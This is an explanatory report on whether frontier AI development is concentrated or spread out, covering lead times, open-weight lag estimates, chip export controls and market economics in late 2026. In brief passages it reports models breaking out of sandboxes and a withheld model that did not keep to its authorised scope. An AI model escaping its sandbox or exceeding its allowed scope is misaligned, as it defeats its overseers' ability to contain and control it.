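# Centralised and Decentralised AI Development: Scenarios and Planning for Several Futures

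## What centralised and decentralised AI development mean

Centralised AI development means that one actor, or a small coalition, builds the most capable AI models well ahead of everyone else. Under decentralised development, several or many independent actors can build models at or near that level. An actor may be a company, a state, or a group of either. The difference affects prices, safety and who holds power, and an institution that prepares for one of these worlds may be poorly prepared for the other. RAND, an American research organisation, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, have published scenarios that use their own definitions.

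A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, so a model can stop being a frontier model without changing. Developers train such a model with a program that feeds it large amounts of text, images and other data and adjusts its parameters until its outputs improve. Parameters are the numbers inside the model that turn an input into an output, and the finished parameters are called the model's weights. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Training at this scale takes a lot of compute, or processing power, which engineers count in operations (FLOP) or in chips. Answering users' requests after training, which is called inference, also takes compute.

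Most users never hold the weights and instead send requests to the developer's servers, through an app or through an API, an interface that connects a customer's own software to the model. Developers usually charge for API use by the token, a fragment of a word. The developer can refuse a request, raise the price or close the account. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them and modify them, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Chinese developers often speak of "open source" models, but in AI the phrase mostly means open weights, as People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) explains. The training data and methods usually stay private, as the Vietnamese business site CafeF notes in *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?* (2026).

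Arguments about concentration are often about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined here as AI able to do any intellectual task a human can, rather than today's models. The stakes are higher with AGI because its owner could supply almost any kind of mental work, but the same terms apply.

### Who builds, who uses, who earns, who decides

The word "centralised" leaves open what exactly lies in few hands. At least four things can, and they need not go together.

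Building is the ability to train a frontier model, and use is the ability to put one to work. Access is wide when most people, firms and states can use near-frontier AI at an affordable price, whoever builds it. Income goes to developers and to the companies that sell them chips and data-centre space, and users keep part of the gain when a service is worth more to them than its price. The rules determine what models may do, who may have them and whether a developer may train the next one.

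AI development, access to AI, the profits from it and control over it can each be centralised without the others. One laboratory could serve billions of people while its shareholders took the profit and a regulator set its terms, or many laboratories could sell only to the rich. The textbook AI Safety Book makes part of this distinction by treating the number of AIs separately from people's access to them. Concentration of power, in which a few people or bodies gain control over others that existing checks cannot undo, is distinct from centralised development, but may result from centralising any of the four or several together.

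*Democratising AI*, a 2023 paper by Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, identified four things AI companies meant when they promised to "democratise" the technology: democratising its use, development, profits and governance. These closely match the four dimensions used here (use, building, income and rules), but the paper defines development more broadly. It includes anything that helps more people contribute to AI design, such as shared models, grants of compute, training courses and tools for people who cannot program. One of its examples is BLOOM, a language model working in 46 languages that more than 1,000 volunteers developed over a year. By that definition, a million people who adapt a downloaded model have democratised development, but they have decentralised it in the sense used here only if some of them could also build a frontier model of their own.

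Seger and colleagues also rank democratising governance above their other three meanings. Democratising use, development or profits is about access, they argue, and access has no value in itself. Its value depends on whether the people it affects would want it. In their example, an AI tool for discovering drugs would greatly benefit a fairly small circle of researchers, but others could use it to find new toxins. A public that weighed this up might well choose to restrict the tool, as publics restrict some medicines and states restrict nuclear weapons by treaty. The restriction would then be the democratic outcome, and open release would override it. Where a speaker only means "available to everyone", they recommend a plainer phrase such as "broad accessibility".

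The ranking assumes that a public without much access to AI can still govern those who have it. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, cite the opposing view that individuals and nations cannot rely on central providers, and so can avoid economic and political disempowerment only if capabilities spread widely. The two views differ on whether votes and courts could still constrain an organisation that had far better AI than everyone else. It is also unclear which public should decide, because, as Seger and colleagues concede, existing democratic institutions reach only as far as the borders of democratic societies, while the models cross those borders. They see most promise in assemblies whose members are chosen by lot from a region or even the whole world.

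### Many sites with one owner, and many owners

Reports that a company has trained a model "across several data centres" or in a "distributed" way can sound as if they describe decentralised development. Kryś and colleagues propose calling training "distributed" when a central entity coordinates one run across several physically distant pools of compute, and "decentralised" when members of a community contribute the compute and no central entity coordinates the run.

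The paper's examples differ in how many parties trained the model and at how many sites. xAI trained Grok 3 alone at one site, and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 alone at several. The startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 with many contributors at many sites. When the paper appeared, there was no example of the remaining combination, in which many parties pool their chips at one site.

Both kinds of training use the same technique. Each site trains a full copy of the model on a different part of the data, and at intervals the sites exchange updates to synchronise their copies. Traditionally this required very fast links inside a single cluster. Newer algorithms let the copies train for much longer between exchanges and reduce the traffic, often by a factor of as much as 500, so something like an ordinary internet connection may be enough. The machines that trained INTELLECT-1 synchronised once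 every 38 minutes.

Training a model across several sites can increase or reduce the number of AI builders, depending on who uses the technique. The largest companies are constrained by electricity. Kryś and colleagues put the largest training runs of 2025 at well above 100 megawatts, with projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030, which few single sites can supply. Training across several sites removes this limit, and they expect it to reinforce the leaders' dominance. By 2025, community projects had produced models of about 10 billion parameters, which did worse on benchmarks than other models of similar size. These results may not show what the projects could eventually achieve, since the teams mainly wanted to prove that training across continents was possible. But the leaders can usually adopt any improvement in method themselves, and they own far more chips. None of the community projects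 was fully decentralised, because some organisation still did part of the coordinating.

### Cases that strain the definitions

Suppose one state project builds the only frontier model and sells its use to everyone at cost. Development is then fully centralised, but access is wide. Most of the gain stays with users because nobody makes a profit, and one government makes all the rules. This access arguably should not count as wide, because the government could withdraw it at any time. The definition of wide access covers only price and availability, so anyone describing such a world also needs to specify who can end access. If the state published the weights, it would lose control over access to the current model, but not to its successor.

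Ten independent developers who all depend on one chip supplier would count as decentralised until that supplier stopped delivering. China in late 2026 comes fairly close to this. It has at least seven notable developers, many of which train on Nvidia chips that they rent abroad or obtain by other routes. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another fifth. On 19 November 2026, a US Commerce Department rule took effect covering overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced compute to companies headquartered in China. Operators already providing such services must have permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship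 Chinese SI models* (2026). A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that the company's major releases, now about six months apart, could come more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas compute.

One decision in Washington can thus slow several competing companies, which is a reason to assess independence at every layer of the supply chain, not only among developers. The degree of dependence varies, however. Paul Triolo, a consultant interviewed by VOA, said that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on foreign data centres, while others mix Nvidia chips with Chinese ones. The dependence may also decrease. Global Times' *MiniMax unveils AI model for Chinese chips as domestic computing advances*, a report in Chinese state media, describes a new flagship model, M4, that MiniMax adapted for inference on Huawei and Alibaba chips. This does not show whether Chinese chips can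 sustain long training runs near the level of the leading Western developers, for which Triolo expects 2027 to be the critical year.

A third awkward case is a model with open weights that few people can afford to run. Moonshot let anyone download Kimi K3.1 Pro from 4 November 2026. The file takes up about 1.56 terabytes, CafeF reports, and running it requires a server with around eight specialised Nvidia cards, which no ordinary household has. Very large operators must also reach a separate agreement with Moonshot; one source put the threshold at 20 million dollars of revenue a year. Still, a hosting company or a university with the right server can run the model without asking Moonshot, and can let others use it. The release therefore increases the number of possible suppliers, but how widely people gain access depends on what those suppliers charge. It changes who controls access more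 than it changes the price, because no single company can any longer refuse a request on behalf of all suppliers. It does little to spread the ability to build models, since someone who holds the weights of K3.1 Pro still lacks the compute and the know-how to train a successor.

A claim that AI development is centralised needs to specify a boundary (a country, an alliance or the world) and roughly how far the leading project is ahead of the second. Suppose two rival countries each have one national project with a domestic monopoly. Development is centralised within each country, where citizens face one developer and one set of rules. If the two projects are level, development is not centralised worldwide, because they are not a coalition and neither can dictate terms alone. If one pulls two years ahead, development becomes centralised worldwide, even though both projects still exist.

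### Lead time and the effective number of developers

The first useful measure is lead time, the number of months between the leading developer reaching some level of capability and the next independent developer reaching it. Lead time differs from lag, which is the time between a capability first appearing at the frontier and its appearing in models that others can obtain. If three companies reach a level in the same week and none of them sells it for a year, the lead is a few days and the lag is a year.

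The other measure is the effective number of developers. Take each developer's share of the total, square it, add up the squares and divide 1 by the sum:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

If four developers have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the squared shares are 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01. These add up to 0.30, and 1/0.30 is about 3.3, so the four developers are equivalent to about 3.3 developers of equal size. The result is below four because squaring gives the large shares more weight. When all shares are equal, the formula gives the actual number of developers. Competition authorities call the sum of squared shares the Herfindahl–Hirschman index.

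| Shares (per cent) | Sum of squares | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 90, 10 | 0.82 | 1.2 |
| 50, 50 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 40, 30, 20, 10 | 0.30 | 3.3 |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0.25 | 4.0 |
| ten developers with 10 each | 0.10 | 10.0 |

The effective number depends on which shares are measured. Shares of compute, revenue and users would each give a different result, and shares of downloads give a poor one. Xinhua reports that Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads over a year from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. That figure leaves out closed models such as Anthropic's flagship, which cannot be downloaded, and it counts a small model that runs on a laptop as much as a giant one. The effective number also does not reflect shared dependence. Ten equal developers with one chip supplier still score 10, though the same formula applied to the suppliers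 gives 1. Nor does it reflect who is ahead, since two companies with equal revenue score 2 even if one has an eighteen-month lead.

Lead time has the opposite weakness, since it is the same whether one rival or forty follow three months behind. It is also hard to measure, partly because most scores for a model come from its own developer. CafeF cites a report that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 16 of 37 tests, based on figures from Moonshot, Kimi's developer. On GDPx, a set of professional tasks in fields such as finance and law from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Opus 5.5 completed 12 per cent, against 5.4 per cent for DeepSeek 4.1 Flash and 2.7 per cent for Zhipu's GLM 5.3. The two sets of results compare Opus 5.5 with different models, so they do not contradict each other, but an observer could infer a short lead from the first and a long lead from the second.

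Release dates are also misleading, because a developer may hold a model back. In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not keep to its authorised scope as well as the company wanted, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Anyone who judged OpenAI's progress by its releases would have missed the earlier model. A six-month lead also represents more capability when the field is moving faster.

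### The position in late 2026

A handful of companies in two countries build models at or near the frontier. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a technical blog's compilation of vendors' announcements, lists new flagship models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI within ten days of each other. Hindustan Times reports that Chinese developers have for some time been about six months behind, and the headline of Ahmed (2026), *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives a possible gap of up to nine months under the new American restrictions. The effective number of developers is harder to estimate because they seldom publish how much compute they use. As a hypothetical example, if the three American companies each had 25 per cent of frontier compute and five Chinese companies each had 5 per cent, the effective number would be five, although there would be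 eight developers. The real distribution could be much more uneven.

Chinese companies vary in how openly they release their models, so describing them as an open bloc facing a closed American one needs some qualification. Moonshot published the weights of its best model, and Tencent and MiniMax have promised to publish theirs. Baidu released only a base version of ERNIE 5.5 Flash, which needs further training before it can serve as a chatbot. Alibaba kept its flagship, Qwen4-Max, closed but opened a smaller model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, in early December.

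Access at the ordinary level is wide for those who can pay. GPT-6.2 went to paying subscribers and API customers but not to free accounts, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI har nettopp lansert GPT-6.2* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 both cost 8 dollars per million tokens of input and 40 per million of output. MiniMax charges 5 yuan (0.75 dollars) and 20 yuan for M4, less than a tenth as much. List prices are only a rough guide to what a task costs, because models differ widely in how many tokens they use. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra outscored Fable 5.2 on one test of agents at 5 per cent of the cost, even though the two have the same price per token.

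Anthropic offers its newest model at two levels of access, one ordinary and one narrower. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that the two are the same underlying model. Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is available to organisations that apply and pass verification, and business customers can also use it inside Anthropic's code-scanning product. When Fable blocks a request in one of the guarded fields, an older model answers instead. Opus 4.8 answers for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

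OpenAI follows a similar practice with GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that OpenAI released the model on 5 November to selected customers in its tier for authorised security work, and planned to give all approved customers in that tier access over the following weeks. Such restrictions can be short. Earlier in 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic went from letting only a handful of organisations use a Mythos-class model to selling a public version in under three months. But the public version had safeguards that the restricted one lacked, so the public did not receive everything that the first users had.

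Evidence on income is thinner, and much of it consists of valuations, which reflect what investors expect a company to earn. Bloomberg reported that in mid-November OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and Anthropic was days from its stock-market debut. A listing lets more people share in future profits but gives them little say over the models. In China, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance can fund AI from their other businesses. Smaller laboratories such as Moonshot and DeepSeek make no profit and must keep releasing models to attract funds, according to Hindustan Times. The number of Chinese developers therefore depends partly on how long investors will keep funding unprofitable laboratories.

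Rule-making is the most concentrated part of AI development. Anthropic and OpenAI decide whom to verify and which requests to block. While training Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic also limited how much they improved at certain skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving the architecture of language models, so customers of either model don't get those skills in full. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. Governments have the most control over hardware. The US Commerce Department will review case by case any requests to serve Chinese customers from overseas data centres, and China has in effect blocked imports of Nvidia's H200, a less advanced chip that the US had cleared for sale there. Open-weight models are the main exception, because anyone who downloads one, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, can remove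 its safeguards without permission.

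## Why AI development concentrates or spreads

Frontier models are expensive to build, and each new one tends to cost more than the last, which limits the number of developers. But the cost of matching an older frontier model falls quickly, and some developers publish their models' weights, so a capability that only one company had soon spreads to many others. How concentrated development becomes depends on engineering, economics, what companies choose to release, and what governments allow.

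### Fixed costs and natural monopoly

A developer pays for chips, researchers and data before it has any customers, and these costs are the same whether a thousand people use the finished model or a billion. Korinek and Vipra (2024) attribute much of the market's concentration to these fixed costs. They reported that the cost of training the most advanced models had grown by a factor of 3.1 a year on average, and that the most expensive model with a public estimate, Google DeepMind's Gemini, had cost about $630 million. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) puts the likely cost of the largest training runs at over a billion dollars by 2027.

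A market is a natural monopoly when one firm can supply all of it more cheaply than several could. Fixed costs create that advantage if serving one more customer costs little, because the firm with the most customers then has the lowest average cost. According to Brookings' *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, one company can also build several models for different uses more cheaply than several companies could build one each.

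The number of developers a market can support is roughly what customers pay each year, minus running costs, divided by the yearly fixed cost of staying at the frontier. If $60 billion is left after running costs and staying at the frontier costs $10 billion, the market can support six developers. If the fixed cost then triples while the market only doubles, it can support four. According to the summary *Korinek & Vipra — Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra observed that the number of developers a market of a given size could support was shrinking fast, but that the market was also growing.

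RAND's *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market* (2024) adapts the general criteria for a natural monopoly to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind GPT, Claude and Gemini. It applies them to the market at the time, which has since changed a great deal. In 2023 GPT-4 was well ahead of its rivals. By October 2024 at least 14 companies had models that beat the original GPT-4 on popular benchmarks, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET). Demand has grown too. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annual recurring revenue above $65 billion, roughly a hundred times the estimated cost of training Gemini. Running costs also matter more now than in a textbook natural monopoly, because newer models reason at length before they answer and so use more compute per request.

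These changes weaken the argument that one company will dominate more than the argument that a small group will. The 14 companies had passed a level first reached 19 months earlier, which is much easier than reaching the current frontier, as only a handful of companies do in late 2026.

### Chips, secrecy and the state

Nvidia has 92 per cent of the market for GPUs, the chips that train most models, according to a figure cited by the Government Office for Science. Even a newcomer with enough money may therefore have to wait for chips. Google, Meta and Amazon have developed their own. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that teams inside those companies probably get the hardware earlier and pay less for it than outside customers do.

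Secrecy also keeps knowledge in few hands. When OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, it published details of the architecture, data and algorithms. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 contained almost none of this. Pilz and colleagues observed that new methods now reached rivals mainly through leaks, independent rediscovery and employees who changed jobs. Security measures against theft have a similar side effect, because when fewer people can see a company's weights and methods, fewer can carry that knowledge elsewhere.

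Governments can reduce the number of developers directly. A licensing scheme adds a fixed cost, which a large company can spread over more customers than a small one can, and a regulator can refuse a licence. Nationalisation could merge several projects into one. The Government Office for Science considers it uncertain whether private companies will keep making the decisions about AI or whether governments, alone or jointly, will take a larger part through partnerships or nationalisation. It describes DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot as effectively public-private partnerships.

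### AI that speeds up its owner's research

A company with the best model can use it to build the next one. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra call this an "intelligence feedback loop" and argue that, taken to its limit, it would leave competitors ever further behind and produce a large monopoly.

In a hypothetical case, company A is four months ahead of company B. A's internal AI makes its researchers 50 per cent faster, and B's weaker AI makes its researchers 20 per cent faster. In one calendar year A completes 18 months of ordinary research and B completes 14.4, so A's lead grows from 4 months to 7.6. If A sold its model to B as soon as it was ready, B's researchers would work just as fast and the lead would stay at four months. The loop therefore depends on the leader keeping its best research tools to itself, at least for a while. Anthropic's decision to limit some AI-research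 skills in Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 is a mild example, if the company has more capable versions for its own use.

There are also reasons to doubt that automating AI research would give one developer a runaway lead. The Government Office for Science notes that frontier developers already use AI in key parts of their research, and that this has produced at least one moderate breakthrough. Full automation, however, would probably require systems that have original ideas and can handle tasks whose results are hard to check. Researchers also need chips to test ideas, so if compute is the bottleneck, a system that generates ideas ten times faster will mostly add to the number waiting to be tested. But a compute bottleneck would still favour whoever owns the most chips, which is usually the leading developer.

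### Why better efficiency works both ways

Training a model of a given quality gets cheaper for two reasons: chips deliver more operations per dollar, and researchers find methods that need fewer operations. Pilz and colleagues combine the two in one function:

p = f(i)

Here i is the money a developer spends on training compute, p is the performance of the resulting model, and f improves over time. Training a model to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, about a 3.8-fold fall each year. This is close to the 3.6-fold fall implied by separate estimates that chips gave twice as many operations per dollar every two years and that image-recognition methods needed half as much compute every nine months. The cost of training language models has fallen at a similar rate. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6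 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

When f improves, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given budget also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect, and the developer with the largest budget benefits from it too. They adapted both concepts from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which made the same point about the amount of data a model needs.

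Suppose that the cost of any given capability falls threefold a year. A new capability costs $1 billion today, and three developers have fixed budgets of $1 billion, $100 million and $10 million. The first can afford it now, the second in about 2.1 years, when the cost has fallen tenfold, and the third in about 4.2 years. But when the second developer can afford it, the first developer's $1 billion buys training that costs $10 billion today, so all three have advanced and their order is unchanged.

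Large developers also raise their budgets. GPT-3 cost $4.6 million, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. In the example, if the first developer triples its spending every year and the second does not, the second falls another six months behind every year. Measured lags are far shorter than this example suggests, partly because followers have raised their spending too and partly because they do not have to discover everything themselves.

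Some tasks have what Pilz and colleagues call a performance ceiling. Once the leader reaches it, better efficiency only helps others catch up. Models have recognised handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, for example. Even at the ceiling, a leader may keep its customers if it has built its model into products they already use, as Google did with its chatbot in search and office software. In fields such as financial trading and litigation, where the aim is to beat an opponent, a small advantage in performance can bring a disproportionate reward. The same improvement in training could therefore open one line of business to competitors and entrench a leader in another.

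### Open release, copying and pooled training

Open release spreads a capability faster than falling costs do, because the recipients don't have to pay for training. The models that spread this way are also getting smaller. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by the research institute Epoch AI, reports that in August 2025 models that fit on a consumer graphics card were matching the frontier of at most a year before. However, if the main publishers of weights decided to sell access only, new models would no longer spread this way.

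A developer can also train its own model on the answers of a competitor's closed model, a technique called distillation. Even an inexact copy can save the developer a lot of work. Closed developers can make distillation harder by limiting accounts or hiding the model's intermediate reasoning, but any useful answer is still potential training data. Someone who steals the weights gets the whole model. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. Theft spreads a model less widely than open release, since a thief has little reason to share it.

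Decentralised training by community projects has had the least effect so far. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that startups in this field had raised about $145 million in total, a fraction of the cost of a single upcoming frontier training run. The volunteer project Folding@home gathered 280,000 GPUs at its peak to simulate proteins, which suggests room for growth, although AI training is so different a workload that the number can't be applied to it directly. Kryś and colleagues think slow connections are better suited to post-training, the later stage in which developers improve an existing model's skills. Communities may therefore do more to improve open models than to build rivals to frontier models.

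### How far behind open models are

The best evidence on the balance of these forces is the lag between closed frontier models and open-weight ones. Epoch measures this lag on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score (GPT-5 scores 150).

Epoch AI found that from January 2023 to October 2025, the best open-weight models lagged the best models overall by an average of 3.5 months, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. It measured the time between the best overall score and the best open-weight score at each level of capability, and counted an open model as having caught up if its score was not statistically significantly lower. The lag varied widely, with DeepSeek-V2 taking about 14 months to match GPT-4, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B for a time equalled Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model.

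Epoch AI estimated that, from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open models lagged the best models overall by an average of four months. For each day, it found the most recent date on which the best model overall was not significantly better than that day's best open model. It counted the open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of random resamples of the benchmark results. Under a stricter rule, which required the best estimate of the open model's score to be higher, the lag was six months. The four-month result does not show that the lag has grown, because it lies inside the earlier estimate's confidence interval and comes from a different method.

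Both figures may be too low. Epoch notes that open models do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones, and that closed laboratories do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, concluded that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also cautioned that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions private, and poor hosting can lower the scores.

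In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers only cyber capabilities. AISI gave the models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, in skills such as finding software flaws. It also ran longer simulated attacks, including one of 32 steps on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks GLM-5.2, an open model that Zhipu released in June, performed like Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the 32-step attack it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI concluded that open models lagged the frontier in cyber by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. It gave the simulated attacks less weight because it had fewer of them, and it warned against drawing conclusions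 about other capabilities.

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index, 2023 to October 2025, average over capability levels | 3.5 months (1.1 to 5.3) |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, January to May 2026, average over days | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks, two open models compared by release date | 4 to 7 months |
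| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber index, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

These estimates are not directly comparable. AISI compared release dates, so its figures describe the lag on the day an open model appears. The lag then grows until the next open release, and Epoch's daily average for 2026 includes that growth. AISI's result also predates any open model that matches Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that showed unusually large gains in cyber capability in April 2026.

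### A constant lag can hide a growing gap

A lag measures time, and what it is worth in capability depends on the speed of progress:

capability gap = progress per year × lag in years

If the frontier advances by 15 index points a year and open models are four months behind, the gap is 15 × 4/12, or 5 points. If progress doubles to 30 points a year and the lag stays at four months, the gap is 10 points. Anyone who watched only the lag would report no change, while the leaders' advantage had doubled. In the other direction, open developers would narrow the gap without speeding up if the frontier slowed down. (The 15 points are close to the recent pace. GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro 159.4 in April 2026, which works out at 13 points a year.)

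Epoch AI also measured the gap directly for early 2026 and found an average of 8 points (with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 11), clearly more than 5. Most of the difference arises because the lenient test counts an open model as level when it is probably still somewhat behind. With the stricter lag of six months, the formula gives 7.5 points, so the six-month lag is better for questions about concentration.

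An open model can trail closed models by only a few months and still score well below the best of them. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 points on another index, the same as GPT-5.4 had scored 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had already scored 60. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, similarly found that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open model for cyber capabilities at its release, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

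The importance of a 10-point gap in the index depends on the task. The gap may make no difference to someone who wants a letter translated, but it matters more to a company looking for flaws in software before attackers find them, or to a laboratory automating its own research. The Government Office for Science similarly considers a three-month lag relevant to the race between developers but "almost nothing" for adoption by society.

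This helps to explain the office's finding, published in June 2026, that the frontier market will probably stay highly concentrated towards 2030, while many capabilities behind the frontier increasingly become commodities, offered by many suppliers in much the same form. There are already signs of this in prices. On cyber tasks that both models solved every time, AISI put the cost per task at $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 28 cents for DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model released five months later. The office based its finding on research and expert consultation and did not estimate how likely its scenarios were, so the finding is better read as an informed expectation than as a measured trend. The expectation would prove wrong if progress stalled long enough for the followers to catch up, which the office acknowledges could happen.

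### DeepSeek's release as a test

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a reasoning model (one trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers). DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a model it had released the previous month. Many observers took the release of R1 as evidence that frontier AI had become cheap and that American chip restrictions had failed.

The compute figures fit the access effect. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained V3 with 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations and OpenAI trained GPT-4 with 2.1 × 10²⁵, about six times as many. V3 still scored 132 on the index, against 122 for the June 2023 version of GPT-4. V3 appeared 21 months after GPT-4's first release, so the compute needed to reach GPT-4's level had fallen by a factor of at least 2.8 a year. This rate is impressive but close to the older estimate of 2.5 for image recognition. The comparison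 covers only training runs and leaves out salaries, failed experiments and whatever DeepSeek learned from other companies' work.

DeepSeek made a recent level of capability available to everyone, but the leading developers released more capable models within months. An updated R1 scored 139.6 in May 2025, one point below OpenAI's o1 from December 2024. By then OpenAI had released o3, which scored 144.2, and GPT-5 followed in August with 150.

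One comparison in the same data fits poorly with the argument from fixed costs. xAI trained Grok 3 with about a hundred times as much compute as DeepSeek used for V3, yet Grok 3 scored only slightly higher, at 138.0 against 136.2 for the March 2025 version of V3. Money appears necessary for staying at the frontier but much less reliable as a way of pulling ahead.

R1's release spread AI capability less in practice than the scores suggest. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* records that R1 became the first really capable open reasoning model four months after o1-preview, OpenAI's first. Open models had taken over a year to match GPT-4. Yet Cloutier and colleagues claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. That is surely too sweeping, but their contrast with 2026 is plausible. They judge GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's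 revenue grow. Access to a model near the frontier matters more once that model is good enough to do paid work.

DeepSeek's R1 is mixed evidence on export controls. The United States had restricted sales of its most advanced chips to China since 2022, but R1 still reached a level that American companies had reached shortly before. This is unsurprising given the access effect, since as training gets more efficient, a fixed supply of chips eventually suffices for any given capability. Controls can still limit the size of the next training run, the number of experiments and the number of customers a company can serve, so R1 was a poor test of whether they can preserve a lead.

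### Which forces policy can move

Governments can do little about the general fall in training costs, which comes from thousands of separate improvements in chips and methods. They have more influence over who gets the hardware, who pays for training and what developers may publish.

Export controls on hardware concentrate AI development among countries with access to chips, though they probably delay rivals more than they stop them. Kryś and colleagues expect the controls to stay relevant even if training across many sites becomes common, because developers would connect their chips differently but need no fewer of them. The delays that Moonshot could face without overseas compute suggest that the effect can be large. Over time, controls also give the restricted country a reason to build its own chip industry, which could leave the world with more independent suppliers.

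Public funding can spread AI development by giving compute to universities and startups, which lowers the barrier for newcomers, or concentrate it by backing a single national champion. *Who Could Fund Future Artificial Intelligence Development?* (Parker, Miller and Levaunt, 2025) sets out possible futures according to who pays for training, since some people expect the private sector to find the money and others doubt it. Training runs are heading past a billion dollars, so a $50 million grant could pay for useful work on open models but not for a competitor at the frontier.

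Release rules influence the open-weight lag most directly. A government could require tests before publication, or a delay for models with dangerous skills. The rules so far are uneven. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported in August 2026 that the White House's voluntary framework included cyber-risk reviews of certain closed models but did not seem to cover open ones. A rule in one country leaves developers elsewhere free to publish, and the strongest open models in 2026 come mostly from China. AISI stresses that a release is permanent. A government that discovers a problem afterwards can therefore do little more than restrict the hosting companies under its jurisdiction.

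## How concentration and wide access would change the economy

A leading AI developer can charge more when it has fewer competitors and a larger lead. Wages, profits and countries' economic positions also depend on who owns the machines and on which work people still do better than AI.

### Price and the cost of training

Suppose users' demand for an AI service follows P = 10 − Q, where P is the price of a unit and Q is the number of units they buy. The first unit is worth almost 10 to its buyer, and each further unit is worth slightly less. Running the model costs 2 per unit. If many companies can offer the same model, a company that charges more than 2 loses its customers to a cheaper rival, so the price falls to 2 and users buy 8 units. Their surplus, the difference between what the units are worth to them and what they pay, is ½ × 8 × 8 = 32.

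A single seller earns (P − 2) × (10 − P), which is highest at a price of 6. Users then buy 4 units, so the seller makes 4 × 4 = 16 and the users' surplus falls to ½ × 4 × 4 = 8. The total is 24, compared with 32 under competition. Nobody receives the missing 8, which is the net value of four more units that were worth more to users than they cost to run.

The AI market in late 2026 lies between these cases. In a standard model of competition among a few firms, each firm chooses how much to supply, taking its rivals' supply as given. Three such firms would sell 6 units at a price of 4, which would recover most of the lost value.

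| Sellers | Price | Units sold | Users' surplus | Sellers' profit before training costs | Lost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 6 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| Three | 4 | 6 | 18 | 12 | 2 |
| Many | 2 | 8 | 32 | 0 | 0 |

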